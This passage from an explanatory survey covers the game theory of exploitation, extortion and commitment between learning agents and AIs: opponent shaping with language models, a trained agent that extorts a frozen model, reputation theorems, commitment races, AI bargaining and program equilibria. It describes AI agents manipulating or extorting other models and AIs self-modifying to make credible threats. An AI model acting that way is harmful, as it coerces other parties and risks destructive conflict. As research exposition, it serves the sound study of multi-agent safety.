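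Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in the same game, so they almost never crashed. Lu and colleagues had trained them mostly against naive learners at first, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. When M-FOS played LOLA, the agent that established its threat first had the advantage. M-FOS lost 0.94 a round and LOLA gained 0.87 when M-FOS started from a random strategy, but M-FOS gained 0.5 and LOLA lost 1.5 when M-FOS could choose its opening strategy.

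### Shaping between language-model agents

Early shaping methods were hard to apply to language models, partly because they relied on calculations that are impractical for large networks. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS by putting the record of play into the model's prompt. The shaper sees the last round's moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, while the naive learner sees only the last round. The learner updates after every 20 rounds and the shaper after 100, so the shaper's training takes account of how the learner changed in between. Both agents started as copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model released in 2024.

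| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated more at first, then gradually withdrew its cooperation until it almost always defected, while the learner kept cooperating. The learner would have earned ten times as much by always defecting. It could also have avoided its loss in matching pennies, since choosing heads or tails at random guarantees an average of 0. A no-regret rule would have prevented both losses in a long enough series, but the standard training method used here gives no such guarantee. In Chicken, the learner got about what a driver who always yields would get, so a no-regret rule wouldn't necessarily have helped.

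Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that the shaper's extra information was not enough by itself to produce these results. The shaper also succeeded against learners that began with different tendencies to cooperate. But training lasted only 200 to 300 rounds of updates, so the learner might have gone back to defecting with more training. The agents could communicate only through their moves, and the researchers didn't test larger models.

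Shaping can benefit the learner as well. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners usually settled for hares, with an average payoff of 1.30 each. When a naive learner played with a shaper, both averaged 3.96. The shaper was still maximising its own payoff, which in this game required the learner to do well.

A model can still be manipulated in this way after its owner freezes its parameters, if it adapts to what it sees during a game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models, which predict and choose moves from the history so far, to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against random fixed strategies. The models learned to identify an opponent's strategy within a game and play a best response. The researchers then froze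 one of these models and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen model, using its adjustments during the game to draw it into cooperating on unequal terms.

When Weis and colleagues trained two such extortioners against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Two extortioners with fixed zero-determinant strategies hold each other to a payoff of 1, but these agents could still change their strategies. Each rewards the other for cooperating more, so each has a reason to cooperate more itself, and the unequal terms disappear as both make concessions.

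The researchers obtained the same cooperative result without training extortioners first, by having each agent play half its games against another learner and half against random fixed strategies, without telling it which was which. When they told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues conclude that the need to adapt within a game makes agents open to extortion, and that this shared vulnerability leads them to cooperate. This works between agents that can both be extorted and are both still learning, but it does not protect a frozen agent from a trained extortioner.

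Language models can also be trained directly to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary training, with each model pursuing its own reward, consistently drove models towards greedy play in several social dilemmas. The researchers instead used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to try to produce agents that cooperate but are hard to exploit. The method adjusts how strongly an agent favours actions that help the other player according to how well the agent has done so far, and pushes it away from helping if it has done worse than expected. This resembles the reciprocity of the human players who withheld cooperation from extortioners.

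Some language models already behave this way without special training for the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered model-based agents in a tournament against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents did about as well as the best strategies, and sometimes better. They retaliated when provoked and adapted quickly when an opponent changed its strategy. These are useful defences against a standard strategy, but Weis and colleagues trained their extortioner against the same model it exploited. Anyone with unlimited access to a deployed model could train an extortioner in the same way.

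## The view that commitment beats adaptation

An extortion strategy works because the other player's best response is to cooperate on bad terms, and binding commitments can work the same way. An agent can predict its opponent perfectly, always choose the best available reply and still get the worse deal in every bargain, because the opponent has made sure that giving in is the best reply. Being exploited here means accepting an unfair share, as the driver who always yields does in Chicken. Learning rules that prevent manipulation do not protect against this.

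In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain power over others by giving up their own freedom to concede. His example is a driver who speeds up until it is impossible to stop, so the other driver has to yield. This works only if the other driver notices in time.

In another of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is any higher. At $16,001, the buyer's total cost would be $21,001, so the buyer would really prefer to walk away. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept, however skilled a negotiator the seller is. But the seller could try to undo the commitment by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would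 leave the third party with nothing.

Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make a firm offer wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. But if the two bargain by letter, both may sign binding offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A person known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't deter them from making their own.

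The target of a threat has similar defences. It can commit first, share the risk with an insurer or make itself impossible to reach. But these work only if the target uses them before the other side commits. After that, ignoring the threat leads to the threatened damage.

### A reputation for never yielding

A player that can't commit to a strategy may still get the benefits of commitment by acting as if it had committed. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a player who faces a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once, cares only about that round and knows what the player did in earlier rounds. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player always uses the pure strategy it would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine prove that in any Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient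 player earns almost as much as it would by actually committing, or more.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a lecture given at MIT, sets out a short proof. Applied to Chicken, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the opponents start with a 1% belief that the driver is unable to swerve, and the driver in fact goes straight every time.
2. An opponent will go straight only if it thinks the driver is at least 50% likely to swerve.
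3. A driver who can't swerve is certain to go straight. By Bayes' rule, each time the driver goes straight, the belief that it can't swerve is divided by the probability that the opponent had given to its going straight. If that probability was 50% or less, the belief at least doubles.
4. A belief of 1% can double six times, to 64%, but not seven times, because it can't exceed 100%. So at most six opponents ever go straight.
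5. The driver earns 0 in those six rounds and 4 in all the others. Over 1,000 rounds, it averages at least 3.976.
6. In equilibrium, the driver can't gain by changing its strategy, so its equilibrium strategy must earn at least this much.

If the opponents had started with a probability of one in a million, the limit would be 19 crashes. The driver's impatience matters more. If it values each round 1% less than the one before, six crashes at the start reduce its guaranteed average to 3.77.

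The opponents need to expect the driver to go straight, but they don't need to be convinced that it can't swerve. The proof also allows them to consider any number of other theories about the driver. The result needs some changes when players move in turn, because opponents may not be able to observe the player's strategy. For example, customers who expect bad food will stay away from a restaurant and never learn that it has improved.

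Economists had earlier found a similar effect in a game where a chain store faces a series of possible competitors. If one enters the market, the store can fight, which leaves both worse off, or accommodate it. When everyone knows the store is free to choose, the last competitor enters, because the store has nobody left to deter and so no reason to fight. The one before it foresees this and enters too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But if there is a small chance that the store always fights, competitors stay out until the last few rounds, however long the series is.

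A reputation can also benefit the other side. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, describes a firm that chooses how much effort to make while a customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the firm earns more from low effort whatever the customer buys, so the customer buys the cheap product and both earn 1. A firm with a reputation for high effort earns 2 and its customers earn 3, so customers benefit from adapting to the firm's apparent commitment.

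### When reputations fail

The opponents in the theorem have no reason to look ahead. Suppose instead that the firm has a single customer who comes back every week. She may suspect that it will make a high effort as long as she buys the cheap product, but a low effort forever once she buys the expensive one. If so, the cheap product earns her 2 every week, while the expensive one would earn her 3 once and at most 1 a week after that. Further weeks of high effort can't disprove her suspicion, because it is about what would happen after a purchase she never makes. As Mailath explains, the firm can convince her that it will keep taking an action, but not that it is the type of firm that always takes it. A one-time customer might have the same suspicion, but it wouldn't affect her choice because the low effort would begin only after her purchase.

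This problem doesn't help the yielding driver much. A driver who goes straight already holds the opponent to the opponent's security value of 1, so the opponent has no worse punishment to fear if it swerves. Wolitzky describes Schmidt's result that, in games of this kind, a player can still profit from its reputation against a patient opponent if the player is much more patient.

Reputation is less reliable between equally patient players. Wolitzky gives an example in which both players want the same outcome and each may be committed to it, but there is still an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing. He suggests that if they want different outcomes, the natural guess is a war of attrition, in which both hold out until one gives up.

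Reputations can also fade. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies opponents who see only an unreliable signal of what the player did. For example, diners judge a cook's effort by the meal, but even a careful cook sometimes serves a bad one. After years of good meals, one bad one hardly affects the cook's reputation, so the cook can occasionally work less hard. These lapses add up, and diners eventually learn that the cook isn't committed to working hard. If they could see the effort itself, a single lapse would reveal this, and fear of being found out could preserve the reputation indefinitely.

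This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which concerns the player's average payoff calculated at the start. A patient player may already have received most of the benefit by the time the reputation fades. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty about the player. Regular updates to an AI model might provide one, since nobody could be sure that the new version would behave like the old.

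Their theorem applies only to behaviour that isn't part of an equilibrium of the single-round game, such as the firm's high effort. Going straight while the other driver swerves is an equilibrium in Chicken, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a reputation for going straight to fade. Reputations for good service are more fragile in this respect than reputations for refusing to yield.

### The race to commit first

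If the first player to commit wins, every player has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. He focuses on "consequentialists", agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's malicious behaviour created the choice they face. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and "cowards" because they will give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation.

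In everyday life, reputation usually matters enough to make resisting threats worthwhile. A consequentialist child, for example, won't hand over lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for this to work.

Whether an agent commits "first", in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time, because a coward submits to any commitment it already knows about. Thinking can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. Once it works out what its opponent has committed to, it will give in, whereas it could have made its own commitment before finding out. One way to commit early is to become an updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation. He compares this to making a large number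 of commitments at once.

The danger is that two agents make incompatible commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about game theory, then each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One might count as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allots, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

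The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, two standards for dividing gains, can give quite different results. Suppose AIs A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they disagree. Each unit is equally useful to both, but B can't use more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. A could have got 100 and B 50, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 units, and each considers the other a bully. They would have agreed if both had committed to the same standard.

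Kokotajlo answers three objections. One is that advanced AIs would foresee this outcome and make better commitments. He replies that the incentive to commit early would push them to act before they had thought enough, so they might not be very wise when they committed. They would all benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by going first.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and could convince others that it had done so more easily than a human could. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against, or have less reason to care about their reputations. Humans also do fight, especially when no authority can stop them.

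The third objection is that an AI that falls for this argument would fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it. He describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

A calculation for Chicken supports part of his argument. Suppose each driver must decide whether to throw out the steering wheel before seeing what the other does. A driver who keeps the wheel swerves if the other has thrown theirs out. If both keep it, they play the symmetric equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each. If the other driver throws out the wheel with probability c, a driver earns 4(1 − c) on average by throwing out their own and c + 2(1 − c) by keeping it. Throwing it out is better whenever c is less than 2/3.

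In the symmetric equilibrium of this larger game, each driver throws out the wheel two-thirds of the time. Both are worse off than if neither could remove the wheel. They crash in 47% of encounters instead of 25%, and their average payoff is 1.33 instead of 2.

If a crash is much worse, with a payoff of −100 instead of 0, each driver throws out the wheel only about 1% of the time, and they crash about once in 5,000 encounters. The prospect of a terrible conflict should therefore discourage hasty commitments, as long as each agent correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. If both put that probability at zero, they both throw out the wheel and crash every time.

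### Bargaining without a shared equilibrium

The calculation assumes that the drivers' beliefs about each other are correct. DiGiovanni (2026) drops this assumption in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. He uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy. In his model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, first prepare to bargain and then bargain. Bargaining begins at time T, when each knows which program the other has committed to. A program is a complete procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails.

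Before T, each agent can take three kinds of action:

- **Commit to something.** The commitment can be partial, such as never accepting less than 50%. Alice could also hand over her remaining decisions to a successor, or promise to follow a particular decision theory, and leave the details until she knows more.
- **Open or close an information channel.** This controls whether she learns what Bob has committed to.
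- **Prepare.** She can think more about possible strategies, for example, or develop better ways to make commitments.

The second option is a version of the advantage Schelling described for people who can't receive messages. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might make a high demand in the meantime, hoping to influence her choice. He has less reason to make that demand if he can see that she has closed the channel through which she receives messages. This is risky, because Bob might close his channel too.

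In the bargaining phase, the agents credibly report their demands and what they will do if they disagree. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its alternative, which might be to walk away or to start a conflict. Their programs can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this, and otherwise insists on at least 50% and fights if they disagree. Her results depend on Bob's program:

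| Bob's program | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Accepts any demand | Alice gets everything |
| The same as Alice's | Each gets 50% |
| Always insists on 70% | They fight |

A conditional program can exploit an agent that always yields and also avoid fighting a copy of itself. But it doesn't prevent conflict with an agent that has committed to an incompatible demand.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It includes only two agents, so it leaves out the effects of reputation, and it doesn't represent strategic choices by the AIs' developers. But it doesn't require the agents to maximise expected utility, to commit at the same time or to be able to read each other's source code.

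For DiGiovanni, the model's most important feature is that it doesn't assume the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. The agents may have to commit before they know which program the other has chosen, and they may not be able to work that out from the game alone. In Chicken, each driver could go straight, expecting the equilibrium in which the other swerves. They would crash, even though each was following an equilibrium strategy. DiGiovanni thinks a good theory of AI bargaining should start by allowing for such mistakes.

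*A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats incompatible demands as a complete failure to agree, but commitments could be less extreme. One reader suggests that two sides who both insist on 51% could divide the resource equally and then each destroy a little of the other's share. Each would destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both would end up with 47%, losing 6% of the resource between them instead of fighting over all of it.

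### What would make a commitment credible

A commitment influences only those who believe it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) reviews ways AI systems might convince each other that their commitments are real, and finds serious weaknesses in all of them. The first is the old idea that AIs could read each other's source code. Systems produced by training may be as hard to interpret as human brains, even for other AIs. Even a readable AI could have set up something in the outside world before being inspected, such as a second program that will act differently.

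A reader of the review proposes that AIs could instead run copies of each other in invented situations to see how they behave. This seems more practical for models with fixed parameters, since each party can test the same system it will later face. But an AI that can prove it won't change isn't necessarily in a strong position. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort frozen models, which were in effect committed to adapting to whatever their opponent did.

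A much more capable system could act as an arbitrator and check whether other AIs mean what they claim. Several AIs might build it together so that none could secretly bias it. Building it could take more resources than the agreements it makes possible are worth, and it isn't clear how capable it would have to be. Using existing trust takes fewer resources. If A and B trust each other because they share components, and B and C trust each other because of their history, then B can vouch for A to C and for C to A.

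An agent might also commit itself by delegating. A company might appoint a manager whose only job is to keep it in a market, so that rivals can't expect to drive it out by making it unprofitable. An AI could similarly delegate bargaining to a system with different goals. The other side would still need evidence of the system's goals and evidence that nobody could change them. Training the system in public for a single negotiation might provide some of this evidence.

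Reputation can make promises credible when others will learn if one is broken. A record of kept promises is weaker evidence when the stakes are rising, because an AI that plans to break an important promise has good reason to keep the minor ones first. If the final dispute might eliminate one of the parties, the winner also has less reason to worry about future dealings.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats. Many methods of making a commitment credible require effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help verify it. Human institutions also favor promises over threats. For example, a kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill a hostage. The need for the target's help is a problem for Kokotajlo's claim that AIs will find it easy to be credible,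 at least when the target can refuse to look at the evidence.

Simple automatic devices are an exception. A machine that retaliates whenever a sensor detects an attack is fairly easy to understand, and it can make a threat credible without help from the target. It is much less suitable for a complex trade agreement. It also can't detect when its designers have overlooked something, and unusual weather has brought nuclear warning systems close to causing launches by mistake.

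## The view that a capable agent would refuse unfair demands

A binding commitment to an unfair demand helps the side making it only if the other side gives in. In Schelling's example, the buyer makes the bet because the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale. If the buyer knew that this seller walks away from any such offer, the buyer would gain nothing from the bet and lose the house. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others conclude that a sufficiently capable agent would refuse unfair demands, and that others would therefore stop making them. Being exploited here means accepting an unfair share, or giving in to a threat, in a way that makes the demand profitable for whoever made it.

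### Why refusing might pay

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a short version of Yudkowsky's argument, that a rational agent should do "at least as well for itself as a rock". Threatening a rock is pointless because a rock can't give in. Any agent can behave like a rock, so an agent that loses more to threats than a rock would is making a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He makes one exception, for opponents that will accept a loss to punish agents for how they make decisions.

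The argument depends on what counts as a threat. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a similar defence in 1984, distinguished threats from warnings. A supplier who says "pay by Friday or I'll burn the goods" is making a threat, because burning them would hurt both sides. "Pay by Friday or I'll sell to someone else" is a warning, because the supplier would lose nothing by selling to someone else, and ignoring warnings doesn't discourage anyone from carrying them out.

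Suppose a blackmailer can spend $50 to do $1,000 of damage, and demands $300 not to. Once the demand arrives, paying is cheaper than refusing. But an agent that always pays will receive the demand at every opportunity and lose $300 each time. An agent that always refuses loses less on average if its reputation keeps the chance of a demand below 30%, even if the blackmailer always carries out the threat.

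Refusing is a good policy, but it can look irrational when a threat comes. Parfit imagines two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The victim ends the forced work by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats. Later the bomber forgets this and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The victim refuses and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it in this case.

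Under Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, a blackmail victim should refuse the demand, even though the secret then comes out. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

An updateless agent, which sticks to the policy it would have chosen in advance, reaches the same conclusion. The standard example is a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays when it sees heads, while an ordinary agent keeps its money. The updateless agent refuses blackmail for a similar reason, and it doesn't need an enforceable bet or other device to hold itself to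 the policy.

### Refusing in proportion

Outright refusal is wasteful if the other side has made an honest mistake about what is fair. Yudkowsky's answer is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that they don't pay. In an ultimatum game over $10, suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $7, the responder accepts with probability slightly under 5/7, so the proposer expects slightly under $5. For any demand of d dollars above 5, the probability is slightly under 5/d:

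| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A proposer that can predict this does best by demanding $5. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the rule and stresses that the responder isn't trying to wipe out the proposer's entire gain, since a real situation may be complicated enough for a proposer to honestly misjudge what is fair. A proposer who sincerely thinks $6 is fair still gets almost $5 on average.

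Against a proposer who demands $7 whatever happens, the rule earns the responder about $2.14 on average, less than the $3 from always accepting. People who withheld cooperation from extortionate programs similarly earned less than they could have. Whether the rule is worth following depends on how many proposers are like this. Suppose the others demand $7 from a responder who always accepts, but $5 from one who follows the rule. The rule then earns more on average than always accepting as long as fewer than 70% of proposers always demand $7.

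How far the probability is below 5/7 also matters. If the responder accepts 70% of the time, a proposer who demands $7 expects $4.90, only 10 cents less than it would get from a fair offer. Demanding $7 from everyone is then profitable if 5% of responders always accept. If the responder accepts only half the time, demanding $7 from everyone isn't profitable until about 43% of responders always accept, but the responder's average against a committed proposer falls to $1.50.

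An agent might avoid these costs by giving way only to opponents whose behaviour doesn't depend on its own. Stepping out of the way of a falling boulder doesn't cause more boulders to fall. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one contributor suggests that updateless agents would also give way to a player whose behaviour is completely fixed, to the extent that doing so doesn't attract more such players. This condition is hard to check. For example, a greedy proposer could send a simple program to bargain that always demands $7. The program's demand is fixed, but the proposer sent it in the hope that responders would give way.

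### Different ideas of fairness

To apply the rule, the responder must already know what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky takes some definition of fairness as given and asks how two agents with different definitions could still reach a deal. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

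Suppose one player thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks 11 for the first player and 13 for itself is fair. If the first player accepted the 11–13 split, it would give others a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor themselves. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because the other then does worse than it would have by agreeing to 12 each. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

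He suggests that each agent prepare a series of offers that starts with its own idea of a fair deal and gets steadily worse for both sides. For example, A and B might be dividing 100 points, with A thinking each should get 50 and B claiming 60. For every point an agent gives up, it requires the other to lose some fraction of a point too. The place where their offers meet depends on this penalty:

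| Penalty for each point given up | A gets | B gets | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 38.9 | 48.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

With no penalty, each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves. Stuart Armstrong proposed this version in reply to Yudkowsky, and it wastes the least. But B then gets 50 points whatever it claims, so it could threaten to raise its claim to 70, which would reduce A's share to 30 without reducing B's. With a penalty of 0.5, the same claim would reduce B's share from 40 to 30. A penalty high enough to discourage inflated claims also destroys more points when two agents honestly disagree.

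The penalty also has to account for the other side's alternatives. A seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half the usual number of paperclips at that price hasn't penalised a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the approach to games with more players, where each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

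### Who responds to whom

DiGiovanni, who developed the 2026 model of AI bargaining, raised several objections to this view in 2023. The refusal rule deters only opponents who adjust their demands to it. The responder doesn't adjust its idea of fairness to the proposer's demand, because adjusting would invite exploitation. A proposer can reason the same way and refuse to adjust its demand. Each then waits for the other to adjust, and neither does.

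This matters unless all capable agents have the same idea of fairness and can count on each other to use it, which DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect. Agents may have to bargain before they are very capable, particularly in a commitment race. Two agents with the same decision theory could still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. There may also be no single best way to bargain, because what works depends on the opponents an agent meets. An AI could learn to be stubborn if most of its opponents gave in easily, or to compromise if most of them were stubborn.

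Updateless agents have the same problem. Each avoids making its choice depend on the other's demand, so two of them are playing a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. If each initially believes the other is 40% likely to go straight, they both go straight and crash.

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he thinks the usual arguments make people too confident of this.

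Yudkowsky replies that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. He expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to outsmart the other. His critics answer that this way of bargaining already assumes an idea of fairness, which other agents might not share. They argue that an AI has a good reason to be stubborn if it expects most others to simulate it and choose their best response to what it will do, and that this reasoning needn't be stupid even if it leads to a fight.

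Yudkowsky has also acknowledged that he doesn't know how to solve the underlying problem. He has described what he would do in the ultimatum game and some properties a general solution should have, but nobody has turned this into a decision theory that covers other kinds of bargaining. The proportional rule is therefore a worked-out answer to one simple game, in which there is only one offer and an equal division is fairly obvious.

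### Bargaining power and information

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that these difficulties come from a basic trade-off. If a driver in Chicken watches the other and swerves whenever the other goes straight, it never crashes. But an opponent who learns this will always go straight. By using information about its opponent, the driver gives the opponent control over the driver's choice. If the driver ignores this information, it keeps its bargaining power but may crash.

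As Kokotajlo also warned, an agent can lose bargaining power just by thinking about what its opponent will do. It can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. The only complete protection is to commit before thinking, when the agent knows least about the consequences.

Greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove the trade-off. A superintelligence would know more game theory than a human, but it would also face opponents whose behaviour is much more complicated. Soto thinks an AI might learn which kinds of facts are usually safe to think about, though different AIs could reach different conclusions about which ones are. He thinks it's less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily without commitment races.

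It is also unclear which agents would survive. Those that commit fully to their early beliefs will sometimes end up in ruinous fights, while those that always adapt to their opponents may lose most of their resources by giving in to demands.

One reply to Soto is that learning about a commitment doesn't force an agent to give in to it. A driver that discovers its opponent always goes straight can still go straight often enough that the opponent would do better by taking turns. Suppose the driver considers taking turns fair, which would give each an average of 2.5. If it goes straight slightly more than 37.5% of the time, its opponent averages slightly less than 2.5. The driver's own average falls to about 0.62, from the 1 it would get by always swerving. This is the proportional refusal rule applied to Chicken, and a driver that follows it doesn't need to avoid learning about its opponent.

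Soto shares the intuition but asks why the driver would accept the loss once it knows that its opponent won't change. The driver might have a reason if it values fairness for its own sake, or if its policy influences opponents who are deciding how to behave. That influence depends on what those opponents are like, so the driver again relies on its beliefs about them.

### A constraint against being exploited

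Kokotajlo, who described the commitment-races problem, is more optimistic about agents that don't judge every choice by its expected consequences. He suggests giving an ordinary expected-utility maximiser a nearly absolute constraint against letting others exploit it. Before acting, the agent would use a classifier to judge whether the action amounted to being exploited, and would reject any that did.

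The classifier might miss some kinds of exploitation, or reject so many harmless deals that it did more damage than the exploiters. An opponent with a copy of the agent could search for a deal that is very bad for the agent but gets past the classifier. Kokotajlo suggests that the classifier could count any deal found this way as exploitation, so the search would succeed only if the agent didn't know that its opponent had a copy.

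One critic objected that the constraint works only against opponents who choose their best response to it. Others might have adopted constraints of their own, perhaps against accepting what they see as too small a share. Kokotajlo replied that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. An agent that never gives in to threats may suffer when someone carries one out, but whoever made the threat gains nothing from it. The critic accepted this definition and pointed out that it makes the claim almost trivially true. An agent can easily avoid exploitation in this sense by always going straight in Chicken, but avoiding it without frequent crashes is hard.

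Kokotajlo agrees that the problem isn't solved, but he thinks that as more agents adopt such defences, threats become less profitable, so there is less reason to commit to making them. Human cultures have also had a long time to develop ideas of fairness that help people with different interests get along, and AIs could learn from that history. Another critic objected that people often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from them may do the same. Kokotajlo answered that many people would pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. This is a reason to expect that a society of AIs could function even if its members were exploitable, provided someone has the power to enforce the rules.

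### Programs that read each other's code

Some of the difficulty disappears if agents can make their behaviour depend directly on each other's. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a "program game" in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

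In the prisoner's dilemma, a very simple program can achieve cooperation by cooperating if the other program is identical to itself and defecting otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz described this equilibrium in 2004, and others had found versions of it earlier. If both players submit the program, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. The weakness is that the programs have to match exactly, so two programs that behave identically would defect against each other if one contained an extra space.

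LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, use mathematical proof to avoid this. Their basic program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It might seem that two such programs would each wait for the other and then defect. Löb's theorem shows that they don't. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

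1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If this statement has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and the statement will be true.
3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The programs can be written quite differently as long as each can reason about the other. If the opponent always defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, so the program defects too and gets its security value.

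Caspar Oesterheld's version uses simulation instead of a search for proofs. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 1% of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.99, which is 0.01 below its security value.

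These programs protect a cooperator from a defector, but they don't necessarily settle how an agent should bargain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players can easily agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and they only need a safe way to achieve it. In Chicken, each player prefers a different equilibrium, and a rule of cooperating only when the other player does can't determine which of them should swerve.

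Even the prisoner's dilemma has unequal program equilibria. Suppose Alice's program cooperates 40% of the time if Bob's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If Bob's program always cooperates, he gets 1.2, more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection, and Alice gets 4.2. Bob could instead submit a program that cooperates only if it can prove that Alice's will. It would find no proof and defect, leaving both with 1. Bob would escape the unfair bargain, but he would be worse off unless Alice responded by changing her program.

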